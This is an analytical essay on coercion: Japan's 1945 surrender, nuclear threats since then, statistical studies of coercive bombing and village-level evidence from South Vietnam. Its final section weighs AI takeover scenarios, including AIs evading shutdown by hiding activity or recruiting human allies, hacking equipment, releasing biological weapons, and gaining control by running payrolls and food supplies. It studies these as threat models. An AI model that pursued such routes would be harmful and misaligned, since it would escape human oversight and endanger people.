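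The historian Barton Bernstein re-examined the Survey's evidence in 1995 and found that it did not support the conclusion that Japan would certainly have surrendered by December without the atomic bombs or Soviet entry. Hasegawa agrees that the Survey's interviews with Japanese leaders overwhelmingly indicate that the bombs and Soviet entry caused the surrender. The Survey's certainty is also hard to accept because, by its own account, three of the six council members were still refusing the Allied terms after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion. They might have given in by December without these attacks, as food ran out, but nobody could have been certain of it.

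Bombing and blockade also worried the leaders because they might cause unrest at home. On 12 August Yonai called the atomic bombs and Soviet entry "gifts from the gods", because they let the government stop the war without admitting that it feared unrest. A few days earlier he had discussed a 10 percent cut in Tokyo's rice ration. Kido had warned in June that worsening conditions could lead to a revolt against the throne, and he met Tokyo's police chief on each of the last three days of the war to hear about possible unrest.

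No revolt took place, and the leaders seem to have cared more about the throne than about civilian deaths. The council rarely discussed the bombing campaign, and Frank found only two recorded references to it. One was Suzuki's remark on the night of 9–10 August that the people could no longer withstand the air raids. At the same meeting, Umezu said that air raids would never make the army surrender. Fear of the kind of uprising Douhet had predicted did influence some leaders, but only after bombing and hunger had done enormous harm.

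### Why no single cause stands out

Hirohito made his first decision to surrender less than four days after Hiroshima, about 24 hours after the Soviet declaration of war reached Tokyo and less than a day after Nagasaki. The blockade and the firebombing had been going on for months. These causes were too close together for historians to separate them by timing, and the documents are too few and too self-serving for historians to separate them that way either.

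Pape's rule helps explain the historians' disagreement. Suppose Japan's leaders valued preserving the old order at 100, saw a 40 percent chance of doing so by fighting on, and expected 25 in further losses. R is then 40 − 25 = 15, and they fight. R falls to 5 if the atomic bomb adds 10 to the expected losses, or if Soviet entry cuts the chance to 30 percent. Only the two together bring it below zero, to −5. But if blockade and firebombing had already raised the expected losses to 35, either shock alone would have made R negative. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

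Historians' guesses differ on whether Soviet entry would have ended the war without the atomic bombs. Hasegawa thinks it almost certainly would have done so before November, and that the two bombs without Soviet entry would not have. Bernstein also thinks Soviet entry would probably have been enough, given the conventional bombing and blockade, but Asada is less sure.

Frank argues that the atomic bombs persuaded the emperor to surrender, Soviet entry helped make the armed forces obey him, and bombing and blockade made the leaders fear revolt. This is more plausible than any explanation based on one cause. But Frank probably gives Soviet entry too little weight in the emperor's decision, because his government had been waiting for Moscow's help until the morning of the Soviet attack.

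### The terms and the emperor's authority

All four explanations concern the pressure on Japan, but what the Allies demanded also mattered. The Potsdam Declaration did not say what would happen to the emperor. On 10 August, Japan accepted the declaration on condition that his "prerogatives" as sovereign remained intact, which could have given him a veto over the occupation's reforms. The Allies refused this condition in the Byrnes Note, which placed him under the Allied supreme commander and said that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government. The note did not promise to keep the emperor, but Suzuki could still argue that there was a "dim hope in the dark", according to a cabinet record summarised by Burr (2005) in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Hirohito kept his throne after the war, but without political power.

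Hasegawa argues that the war might have ended sooner if the July declaration had explicitly promised a constitutional monarchy and Stalin had signed it. Frank cites a July exchange as evidence against this. Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, urged Togo to accept unconditional surrender if the imperial house survived, and Togo firmly refused on 21 July. Burr suggests that Togo probably could not or would not sound soft in an official cable, so the refusal may not show what he privately thought. But Hasegawa acknowledges that the army would still have insisted on its other three conditions. A promise alone would probably not have ended the war in July, though it could have strengthened those who wanted peace.

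After the Japanese government accepted the terms, it still had to get its forces to stop fighting. It had as many as six million men under arms across Asia and the Pacific, and no Japanese unit had surrendered as a whole during the war. The American chiefs of staff feared that they might never find a government able to make these forces stop. On 10 August Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned Truman that fighting them outside Japan could cause as many casualties as twenty battles like Okinawa.

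The army's commands in China and Southeast Asia, which together had between a quarter and a third of Japan's military personnel, at first announced that they would not comply with the surrender. In the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, the defenders ignored an order to halt and nearly defeated the first Soviet landing. It was not clear that all of Japan's forces would surrender until at least five days after the broadcast.

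Japan's armies obeyed the surrender order largely because it came from the emperor through commanders who still controlled their troops. The Allies therefore benefited from leaving him alive and able to communicate. An atomic bomb on central Tokyo might have killed the only person who could both break the war council's deadlock and persuade the armies to stop fighting.

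## Nuclear threats since 1945

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but several have threatened to. Such a threat makes C in Pape's rule, the loss a state may suffer by resisting, far larger than ordinary bombing could. But the rule multiplies C by p(C), the chance of suffering that loss, so a terrible threat that hardly anyone believes may have little effect. Suppose a government has an even chance of keeping a province it values at 100, and a nuclear strike would inflict a loss of 1,000. It should concede only if it thinks a strike is more than 5 percent likely. At 2 percent, R is 50 − 20 = 30, so the government holds out.

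### Counting threats and counting crises

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state, the challenger, demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those without. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and past conflicts, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers could have been due to chance. They also found no nuclear advantage under looser definitions of success that allowed some fighting or partial compliance.

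By contrast, Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, divided them into 52 pairs of opponents, and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win.

Kroenig's explanation builds on Schelling's idea of brinkmanship. A leader may not be willing to start a nuclear war deliberately, but can let a crisis become so dangerous that one might start anyway. Each side then has to decide how much risk to accept before backing down. If backing down is worth zero, a state should hold on while

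r < V / (V + W)

where r is the risk of nuclear war, V is the value of winning the crisis and W is the loss from a nuclear war. Suppose winning is worth 10 to both sides, but war would cost one side 90 and the other 190. The first will accept a risk of up to 10 percent and the second only 5 percent, so the second should back down first. Kroenig argues that a larger arsenal lowers W for its owner. Charles Glaser, in a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, doubts that this matters once each side can destroy the other whatever happens. Extra warheads would then make little difference to W.

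Sechser and Fuhrmann, in a blog exchange with Kroenig, pointed out that the side with more nuclear weapons had won only 10 of the 20 crises by the original dataset's coding, and compared this to a coin flip. The comparison is unfair to Kroenig because the side with fewer weapons won only two of the other ten crises, and eight had no winner.

Their stronger objection is that many of these victories did not involve compellence. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the United States sent warships and China did not attack Taiwan, so the dataset records an American win. If American nuclear weapons helped, they did so by deterring China. The dataset also records an American victory over the Soviet Union in 1964, when Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, even though the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union.

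In the same exchange, Kroenig criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann's study, objecting that almost nothing predicted success in their data and that weaker states did better than strong ones in some of their models. Kroenig thought this suggested the data were flawed. Another explanation is that strong states may use their advantage to demand more. If a nuclear state demands a province, a non-nuclear state demands a village, and each succeeds half the time, their success rates are equal but the nuclear state gains more. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. This counts against the explanation, but the measure is crude because it counts the village and the province equally as demands for territory.

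### How few nuclear threats there have been

Neither study tests nuclear threats directly. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that most of the cases in both involved no nuclear threat. They found only ten demands since 1945 that a state had backed with an open or implied threat of nuclear attack.

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig | Downes and Glaser |
|---|---|---|---|
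| Cases | 210 demands backed by a threat of force, 1918–2001 | 20 crises between nuclear states, 1950–2001 | 10 demands backed by a nuclear threat since 1945 |
| Success | Target meets every demand without the challenger using force | State wins the crisis | Target does what the threat demanded, plausibly because of it |
| Result | 20 percent for nuclear states, 32 percent for others | Side with more weapons wins more often | 3 of 10 |
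| Share of cases with a nuclear threat | About 12 percent of those with a nuclear challenger | About 17 percent | All |

The three successful threats were against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1962 and China in 1969. The United States had already destroyed Hiroshima when it threatened Japan with more atomic bombs. Of the other nine threats, two succeeded without any nuclear attack. With so few cases, reclassifying one would change the success rate substantially.

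People can easily disagree about whether a nuclear threat worked, as the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 shows. After Chinese troops attacked Soviet forces on a disputed border island in March, the Soviet government wanted China to return to talks about the border. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear sites, and China did not respond. In August Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a real attack on those sites. China began evacuating people and industry from its cities, and on 7 October it agreed to talks without preconditions.

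Downes and Glaser call the Soviet threat against China a success. Sechser and Fuhrmann call it a feeble success because China conceded almost nothing in the talks that followed, and they count it as a failure in their main statistics because there had been some fighting. Kroenig used a dataset that recorded a stalemate, but changed the result to a Soviet victory. All of these descriptions are defensible, but the Soviet Union risked a great deal and gained little more than China's attendance at the talks.

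Higgins and colleagues report in *Survivability Not Superiority* that Kroenig's result does not hold under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and modelling the data. Downes and Glaser add a reason why arsenal size might not predict results even if it matters. Leaders usually know about an opponent's weapons before a crisis and take them into account. Those who are easily frightened give way early or avoid the quarrel, so those who receive a nuclear threat tend to be determined. Arsenal size should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. Their argument, published in revised form as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), is plausible, but ten cases are too few to test it.

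### Eisenhower and Korea, 1953

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the Korean truce talks had stalled over whether prisoners of war should have to go home against their will. The war ended in July, with the prisoner dispute settled largely on American terms. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later said that nuclear threats had made China settle. In the best-known version, Dulles sent a warning in May through the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who denied passing it on. Downes and Glaser conclude that none of the ways Washington supposedly delivered the threat stands up to scrutiny, and they leave Korea off their list.

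The dates also fit Stalin's death better than they fit a nuclear threat. Stalin, who had encouraged China and North Korea to keep fighting, died on 5 March. Two weeks later his successors decided to seek an end to the war, and on 30 March China offered its main concession on prisoners. Dulles did not visit Nehru until late May.

China had good reason to worry about American nuclear weapons even without receiving a direct threat. Eisenhower's government was discussing their use, and President Truman had said publicly in November 1950 that the United States was considering it. But China had sent its army into Korea without nuclear weapons of its own, and it kept fighting after Truman's remark. American nuclear weapons may have eased the last compromises in June 1953, but there is no good evidence that a threat produced those compromises.

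### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and sent the navy to stop more weapons from arriving. On 24 October American nuclear bombers went to the second-highest level of alert. Four days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

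The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest case for a nuclear threat that worked. The United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, which seems to support Kroenig's view that nuclear superiority helps a state prevail, but it had an equally clear advantage in conventional forces near Cuba. It could have bombed the missile sites or invaded the island, and Khrushchev could not have stopped it. Either advantage could explain the American success, so we can't tell from this case which of them mattered.

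Kennedy also made concessions, publicly promising not to invade Cuba and secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that Kennedy concluded during the crisis that nuclear superiority was useless. Their reading fits the bargain, because a president who thought he could safely win a nuclear war would have had less reason to trade away missiles. Fear of nuclear war probably influenced both leaders, which is why Downes and Glaser credit both with some success.

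Khrushchev also gave up very little compared with Japan in 1945. The missiles had been in Cuba for only a few weeks, and removing them left the Soviet Union's territory and government untouched. Kennedy did not also demand the removal of Fidel Castro's government. Downes and Glaser add that Khrushchev had expected to install the missiles before anyone noticed, so he had not prepared himself for a nuclear confrontation.

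### Russia's threats since 2022

Russia has made many more nuclear threats over Ukraine than any government made in the crises of 1953 or 1962. The *Russian Nuclear Threats Timeline*, from the campaign site Vatnik Soup, lists 130, though it probably defines a threat broadly. Three days after the invasion began in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin announced a higher alert for Russia's nuclear forces. That September, with his army in retreat, he said that he would use every means available to defend Russian territory and that he was not bluffing. He then declared four partly occupied Ukrainian regions to be Russian.

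In *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) judges that concern about nuclear war was greater in autumn 2022 than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Ukraine kept attacking anyway. In November 2022 it retook Kherson, the capital of one of the four regions Russia claimed to have annexed, and Russia withdrew without using a nuclear weapon. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia itself.

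The threats may have had more effect on Ukraine's backers. President Joe Biden refused to send American troops or shoot down Russian aircraft over Ukraine because he feared a world war. The United States delayed sending some weapons and did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia until November 2024. But Biden might have been just as careful if Putin had never mentioned nuclear weapons, since everyone knew Russia had them. Western governments also had other reasons for delay, including small stocks of missiles, and they gradually supplied tanks, fighter aircraft and missiles despite Russian warnings.

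Keeping NATO troops out of Ukraine is deterrence. It greatly helped Russia by letting it fight for territory by brute force without having to fight the United States, but it did not make Ukraine hand over anything. This is consistent with Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument, because they doubt only that nuclear weapons help a state compel others.

Ukraine has since become bolder. In June 2025 it smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and attacked air bases, destroying nuclear-capable bombers. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) treats the attack as part of a wider trend in which nuclear states can no longer rely on their arsenals to prevent conventional attacks.

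On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) notes that Medvedev has limited direct power and that he also said any response would be proportionate. A week earlier, Putin had joined the American and Chinese presidents in declaring that nobody could win a nuclear war. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Medvedev wanted to frighten Western governments into limiting Ukraine's attacks inside Russia.

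If so, Ukraine was not the main audience. Downes and Glaser's list of ten threats includes no Russian threat against Ukraine, although they thought Putin might make one if he were losing the war, and that it could win limited concessions. Ukraine's refusal to give in is therefore good evidence that vague warnings don't work, but weaker evidence about a clear ultimatum with a deadline and warheads visibly moving out of storage.

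### Why attackers hold back

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying one out would usually leave the attacker worse off. A nuclear strike may destroy the land, factories or hostages the attacker wants. Britain had nuclear weapons when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, but using them on the islands would have killed the people it wanted to free. Conventional forces can often take what the attacker wants, which gives the target even less reason to expect a nuclear strike.

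The most obvious danger of using nuclear weapons is retaliation, if the target or its patron also has them. If neither does, the attacker could still face sanctions, lose allies and see neighbours rush to build their own nuclear weapons. Russia, for instance, relies heavily on trade with China, whose leader publicly opposed nuclear threats in November 2022. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes a long debate over whether fear of retaliation or moral restraint better explains why governments have not used nuclear weapons since 1945; either would make a threat less believable.

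Sechser and Fuhrmann add that a state trying to compel another rarely has enough at stake to accept the consequences of using nuclear weapons, because it has usually been living without the thing it demands. Nuclear threats are more believable as deterrence because a government defending itself against conquest may have nothing left to lose. Past failures to compel are therefore weaker evidence about a desperate attacker, as a nuclear state losing a major war might be.

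Some of these restraints would apply to any attacker. Any attacker that wants to use a city, for example, has a reason not to destroy it. But retaliation restrains a government mainly because it has cities and people of its own that an enemy can find and hit. Sanctions work only on an attacker that needs to trade, and losing allies matters only to one that needs them. Moral condemnation may not matter to an attacker that neither shares the moral view nor depends on people who do. An AI system, or any other attacker that was not a state, might escape most of these restraints, so its threats could be easier to believe. But the target would then have less reason to trust its promises, because states often keep agreements for fear of the same penalties.

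## How often coercive bombing has succeeded

The outcomes of most air campaigns described so far could have more than one cause. Comparing many campaigns can't settle why a particular government gave in, but it can show what kind of pressure usually went with success. Two studies have tried to count every attempt at coercion from the air, and both found that most failed.

### Pape's forty cases

In *Bombing to Win*, Pape listed 33 air campaigns between 1917 and 1991. He divided them into 40 cases because the pressure on some targets changed during a campaign. A campaign qualified only if the attacker demanded something important and made a threat the target understood. Pape therefore excluded much of Britain's "air policing" of its empire, reasoning that people might give way over small matters under hardly any pressure. In 1934, for instance, British aircraft bombed Quteibi tribesmen in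 Aden to make their leaders pay a fine of 500 dollars and hand over some caravan raiders.

He then rated how vulnerable the target's civilians and military plans were. Civilian vulnerability was "high" if at least 1 percent of the population might die despite precautions. Military vulnerability was "high" if the target could no longer be sure of taking or holding the disputed territory, even with extra effort. He counted an attacker as successful if the target met the attacker's demands before final defeat.

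Attackers succeeded in 16 of the 40 cases, or 40 percent. Pape expected conventional attacks to work only when military vulnerability was high, and nuclear threats to work through the danger to civilians. The outcomes matched his theory in 37 cases. Leaving out the four nuclear cases, all of which he counted as successes, gives these results:

| Successes in conventional cases | Military vulnerability high | Military vulnerability medium or low |
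|---|---|---|
| Civilian vulnerability high | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Civilian vulnerability medium or low | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 |

Attackers succeeded in 12 of the 15 cases in which the target's forces were in serious trouble, and in none of the other 21. Overall, a third of attempts succeeded whether or not the danger to civilians was high.

The best test of punishment by itself is the six cases in which civilians were in great danger but their side could still fight effectively. These were Ethiopia in 1936, China from 1937, Britain in the Blitz, Germany up to 1944, Japan before August 1945 and the Afghan rebels of the 1980s. None of them gave in. But six is a small sample, and even if such campaigns worked one time in five, all six would fail about a quarter of the time.

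Pape's ratings include military trouble from any cause, so the 12 successes in 15 cases are not a success rate for bombing armies. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and threatened to destroy Utrecht, but German paratroopers had also seized key bridges that the Dutch had planned to blow up. Pape's figures are good evidence that states often concede when they are losing, but they don't show how much of the losing was due to aircraft.

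They are also a poor guide to attacks on infrastructure, because the civilian scale is based on deaths. Serbia in 1999 and Ukraine since 2022 lost far less than 1 percent of their civilians. Both would be "medium" at most under a literal reading of Pape's definition, however long their people went without power or heating.

### Horowitz and Reiter's fifty-three cases

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, extended the count to 1999. They found that 19 of 53 attempts succeeded, or 36 percent, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* The successes include cases where the target gave in to a threat before any attack, or soon after one.

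If we treat the 53 attempts as a random sample of similar disputes, the underlying success rate probably lies between 24 and 49 percent. The same calculation for Pape's 16 successes in 40 gives 26 to 55 percent. The two results are compatible, but they are not independent, because many of the same wars appear in both lists. Neither range accounts for mistakes in deciding which attempts succeeded.

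Horowitz and Reiter used probit, a statistical method that estimates how several factors together change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. They found that coercion was more likely to work when the target's military was more vulnerable. They found no effect from civilian vulnerability or the target's type of government, but with so few cases, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of either.

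Attackers did worse when they demanded a change of leadership. This fits Mueller's point that leaders resist longer when complying would mean losing their position. But attackers may also reserve this demand for their worst enemies, whose governments might have resisted a smaller demand too.

A success rate also doesn't measure how long success takes. *Time Bombs* (Allen 2007) studies the length of coercive bombing campaigns. Length matters because an attacker that wins a concession after three years may have lost more than it gained.

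### Disputed codings

Pape's theory depends on separating denial from punishment, but many attacks do both. For instance, Venable and Lukasik point out in *'Bombing to Win' at 25* (2021) that the 1991 attacks on Iraq's power grid had mainly military aims but were also meant to affect civilians. They add that decapitation overlaps with denial, because military commanders are part of the armed forces.

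Pape counts the Munich crisis of 1938 as a German success, although no bombs fell, because Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to give up the Sudetenland, its fortified border region. British planners feared enormous losses from bombing, but Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain had also concluded privately in March that nothing could stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. Either the fear of bombing or the belief that Czechoslovakia could not be defended could explain his decision to press for the concession.

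Pape gave Britain and France the same ratings for the Polish crisis of 1939, yet that time they went to war. His two ratings don't account for Hitler having broken the Munich agreement in the meantime, which gave both countries less reason to believe that another concession would satisfy him.

At least five other codings are open to argument:

- **Ethiopia, 1936.** Pape rated its military vulnerability only "medium", although Italy was about to conquer it. He had no evidence of the emperor's own view and relied partly on an adviser who was still hopeful in mid-April.
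- **Poland, 1939.** Pape counts Warsaw's surrender as successful coercion. By then the Polish government had fled abroad and organised resistance had nearly ended, so this looks more like brute force.
- **Korea, 1953.** Pape attributes the armistice to a nuclear threat, but Downes and Glaser found no good evidence that China received one. Without the threat, his theory would have predicted failure.
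- **Suez, 1956.** Pape credits Soviet nuclear threats with making Britain and France withdraw from Egypt. Most historians put more weight on American financial pressure on Britain.
- **Iraq, 1991.** Pape counts Iraq's offer to leave Kuwait as a success, but Washington rejected the terms and drove its army out.

If all five counted against Pape, his theory would fit 32 cases instead of 37. That is still much better than tossing a coin, the comparison he uses, but since most campaigns fail, a better comparison is always predicting failure. That would be right in 24 of the 40 cases by Pape's codings and in 27 after the changes, so the theory's lead would shrink from 13 cases to five. A critic who looks for doubtful cases can always find some, and some of the others may be wrong in Pape's favour. Still, the evidence for his theory is weaker than 37 out of 40 suggests.

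Pape also knew how each case had ended when he rated it, and hindsight makes it easy to find signs of hopelessness where a government surrendered and signs of hope where it fought on. He also rated civilian danger loosely. He called it "high" for Britain in the Blitz, although German bombing in 1940 and 1941 killed about 44,000 people, roughly 0.1 percent of the population. His ratings reflected what people expected as well as what happened, which is reasonable but makes them more subjective.

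Venable and Lukasik also object that Pape counts bombing as a success only if the enemy surrenders well before complete defeat. He therefore codes the bombing of Germany in 1945 as a failure, although it made the Allied advance much easier. Their objection is fair if the question is how aircraft help to win wars, but Pape's coding is right for deciding whether bombing makes a society submit. They mostly agree with him on that question, as they think bombing is unlikely to make civilians revolt, especially against totalitarian governments.

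In his 2022 article, Pape argued that later wars support his theory. Aircraft and a ground army work together like a hammer and anvil, because troops who mass to face the army are easy to bomb and troops who scatter are easy for the army to defeat. In Afghanistan in October 2001, a month of American strikes on command posts failed to kill the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. In November aircraft began supporting attacks by local Afghan forces, and the Taliban's front lines collapsed within days. But air power succeeded there through brute force rather than coercion, because the Taliban lost control of the country without agreeing to any demand. The same is true of Islamic State, which American aircraft and local armies drove from its territory in Iraq and Syria by early 2018.

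Pape also acknowledged that Kosovo may be the one case in a century in which punishing civilians worked, though he gave more credit to the threat of invasion. He argued that NATO was hitting fewer new strategic targets in the last weeks, but this is weak evidence that punishment failed, because the air campaign as a whole was still intensifying.

### Disputes that never enter the count

As with nuclear threats, measured success rates may be too low because the easiest successes leave no record. Suppose attackers confront 100 governments, and 60 give way as soon as they see bombers assembling. If 10 of the other 40 concede after an open threat or an attack, a researcher who counts only those 40 will find a 25 percent success rate, although 70 of the 100 gave way. Horowitz and Reiter partly avoid this problem by including threats that worked without an attack, but a government may concede before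 anyone threatens it openly. Pape also leaves out minor demands, which probably lowers his rate.

Pape's rule of counting only clear threats may have the opposite effect. He accepts that leaving out vague threats may make threats against civilians look more effective than they are, because vague threats are usually less believable. For example, he left out President Truman's decision to send B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, because there was no evidence that the Soviet Union took it as a threat to attack.

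Attackers may also turn to punishment when their prospects are poor. The political scientist Alexander Downes argued in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) that states attack civilians mainly when long, costly wars make them desperate, or when they want to annex territory. Germany fired its V-weapons at London when it was already losing. If many punishment campaigns begin this way, their failures partly reflect the attacker's weak position. But an attacker's weakness can't explain why Japan held out through months of firebombing in 1945, when the United States was clearly winning.

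### Bombed and unbombed villages in South Vietnam

Comparing places within a single war avoids some of these difficulties. American records from South Vietnam make this possible because they show where aircraft attacked and who controlled each hamlet, or small cluster of houses. Researchers can use them to test whether bombing made villagers obey the South Vietnamese government or drove them towards the Viet Cong.

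Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), studied more than 10,000 hamlets between July and December 1969. American officers had answered detailed questions about Viet Cong activity in each hamlet, and the military used their answers to rate it on a five-point scale from full government control to full Viet Cong control. Kocher and colleagues counted a hamlet as bombed if aircraft had attacked within two kilometres of its centre.

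Aircraft bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as hamlets under full government control, so researchers compared hamlets that had the same control rating in July. Among those fully under Viet Cong control, 74 percent of the hamlets bombed in September were still fully under its control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed that month. The researchers also matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, wealth, terrain and earlier control. By this comparison, bombing made a hamlet under moderate government control about 10 percentage points less likely to stay that way.

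Commanders might still have bombed places where they expected the Viet Cong to advance. To address this, Kocher and colleagues used each hamlet's ratings in July and August to predict whether aircraft would bomb it in September. They then estimated how the predicted bombing affected control in December, allowing for the September rating. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) object that this method works only if the earlier ratings had no other connection with later control, which they think unlikely.

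Dell and Querubin found a more convincing comparison. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score from 1 to 5, then printed it rounded to a whole number. A hamlet scoring 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one scoring 2.51 as a 3, although they were almost equally secure. Planners used the printed scores to help choose targets, so hamlets just below a cut-off were more likely to be bombed than those just above it. Which side of the cut-off these hamlets fell on was close to random. During a trial in 1969, the computer calculated the scores but nobody distributed them, and hamlets just above and just below the cut-offs did not diverge.

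Dell and Querubin estimated that increasing bombing from zero to the average level in their sample made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad, compared with an average of 38 percent. It also made an active Viet Cong political organisation 25 points more likely and Viet Cong attacks 9 points more likely. The South Vietnamese government became 25 points less likely to collect taxes there. Few people left their villages, although some strategists had hoped that bombing would drive them into the cities, where the government could control them more easily.

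Kocher and colleagues suggest that bombing backfired because it hit people whether or not they helped the guerrillas, so refusing to help gave little protection. If a neutral villager has a 5 percent chance of dying in an air raid and a guerrilla who knows where to hide has a 3 percent chance, joining the guerrillas is safer. Such bombing does not meet Schelling's condition for coercion, that complying brings safety. The size of these effects probably does not carry over to wars between states, because bombed Londoners and Germans had no comparable rival force living among them that they could join.

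The results also do not hold for every insurgency. Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random. Kocher and colleagues point out that fewer attacks might mean that guerrillas already controlled a village and had no need to fight. But Dell and Querubin found that bombing in South Vietnam increased both the guerrillas' presence and their attacks, so differences in what the studies measured are unlikely to fully explain the conflicting results. Kocher and colleagues also suggest that Chechen fighters depended more on their own communities, which could press them to stop. The Viet Cong had a national organisation and outside support, so a frightened village had much less power over them.

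## Whether an AI takeover would need people to submit

States that bombed or blockaded other societies, or cut off their electricity, usually wanted a decision from them, such as a surrender, a troop withdrawal or a signed agreement. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, might not depend on any such decision. How far the wartime record counts against takeover scenarios therefore depends on what the AI would need from the people it attacked.

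### What the scenarios describe

Holden Karnofsky argued on the blog Cold Takes that AI systems working together could defeat humanity, meaning people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He doesn't assume that the AIs are smarter than people. He estimates that a company that had trained an AI to do any job a person can do remotely could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies would first need servers that people couldn't shut down, which they might get by hiding their activity or recruiting human allies. They could then build weapons, spread a disease, or break into enough computer systems to "disable or control most others' equipment".

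*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a simpler route, in which an AI takes over humanoid robots and uses them to release biological weapons, leaving people unable to respond. "Having subdued resistance", it gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. The paper also describes a loss of control without any attack, in which companies and armies come to rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would have unacceptable consequences. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of views on AI, reports that some experts expect the first state with vastly superhuman AI to be able to neutralise its opponents' defences using few resources.

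Unlike Douhet's scenario, these do not rely on frightened crowds demanding surrender. Karnofsky's AIs threaten mainly the people whose help they need, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against inferring extinction or permanent loss of control from severe disruption. People live in many places and circumstances, so a complete scenario has to explain why none of them could intervene, adapt or recover.

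### Four things an AI might want

An AI might want people to work for it, leave it alone, be unable to organise against it, or be dead. The wartime record bears most directly on work and obedience, because both would require millions of people to cooperate every day. Destruction has been a poor way to get such cooperation. German workers kept working under Allied bombing partly because their government controlled the police and the relief system, and Saddam Hussein's control of rations helped him survive sanctions. An AI that wanted workers would probably gain more from running a country's payrolls and food supply than from cutting off its electricity.

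People whose work an AI needed would also have some leverage. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an all-powerful AI with no concern for human welfare might leave people part of what they produce. Suppose they produce 100 units a year. An AI that takes all 100 gets nothing afterwards if the producers starve, while one that takes 60 a year has 120 after two years. If the AI cares little about future output, people can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless it pays in advance. This argument fails once the AI can get what it wants more easily without people. Even if people kept 40 units, it would still be a takeover, because they would keep them only as long as an AI they couldn't defeat allowed it.

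An AI that only wanted people to leave its computers alone would be trying to deter interference, which is probably easier than forcing people to change what they are already doing. The failures of coercive bombing are therefore weaker evidence about this aim. Karnofsky imagines AIs with a base dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Dependence could also protect an AI, without any threats, if switching it off would stop food deliveries and wages.

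Incapacitating a society doesn't depend on what its people want, so evidence about morale is irrelevant. Evidence about how quickly societies repair damage and ration what is left still matters. Killing everyone would require even less cooperation. The wartime record provides little evidence about whether an AI could do it, because no state has tried to exterminate humanity and none of the campaigns used an engineered disease.

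### The case that people would hold out

The wartime record gives sceptics a strong argument that attacks on infrastructure would not make people submit to an AI. Societies adapt to losing things that planners considered essential. North Vietnam scattered its fuel in drums, Iraqi engineers patched their grid with salvaged parts, and Ukraine is in its fifth winter of attacks on its power supply. Attempts to coerce states by bombing succeeded in only about a third of cases, mostly when the target was already losing on the battlefield. They were less successful when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, and an AI takeover would demand more than that. People who expected to die or to lose control of their future forever would have little to gain by giving in.

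The sceptic can add that an attacker with no forces on the ground cannot enforce its orders. The United States and Israel killed Iran's leader and bombed its police headquarters, but they could not make the surviving officials obey. An AI with no soldiers would have trouble enforcing an order to stay away from its data centres.

The weakest part of some sceptics' argument is the claim that attack makes people hate the attacker and fight harder. The Survey found almost no sign that bombing stiffened German resistance, although bombing in South Vietnam did strengthen the Viet Cong. But the sceptics don't need this claim, because it is enough for their argument that misery rarely produces surrender.

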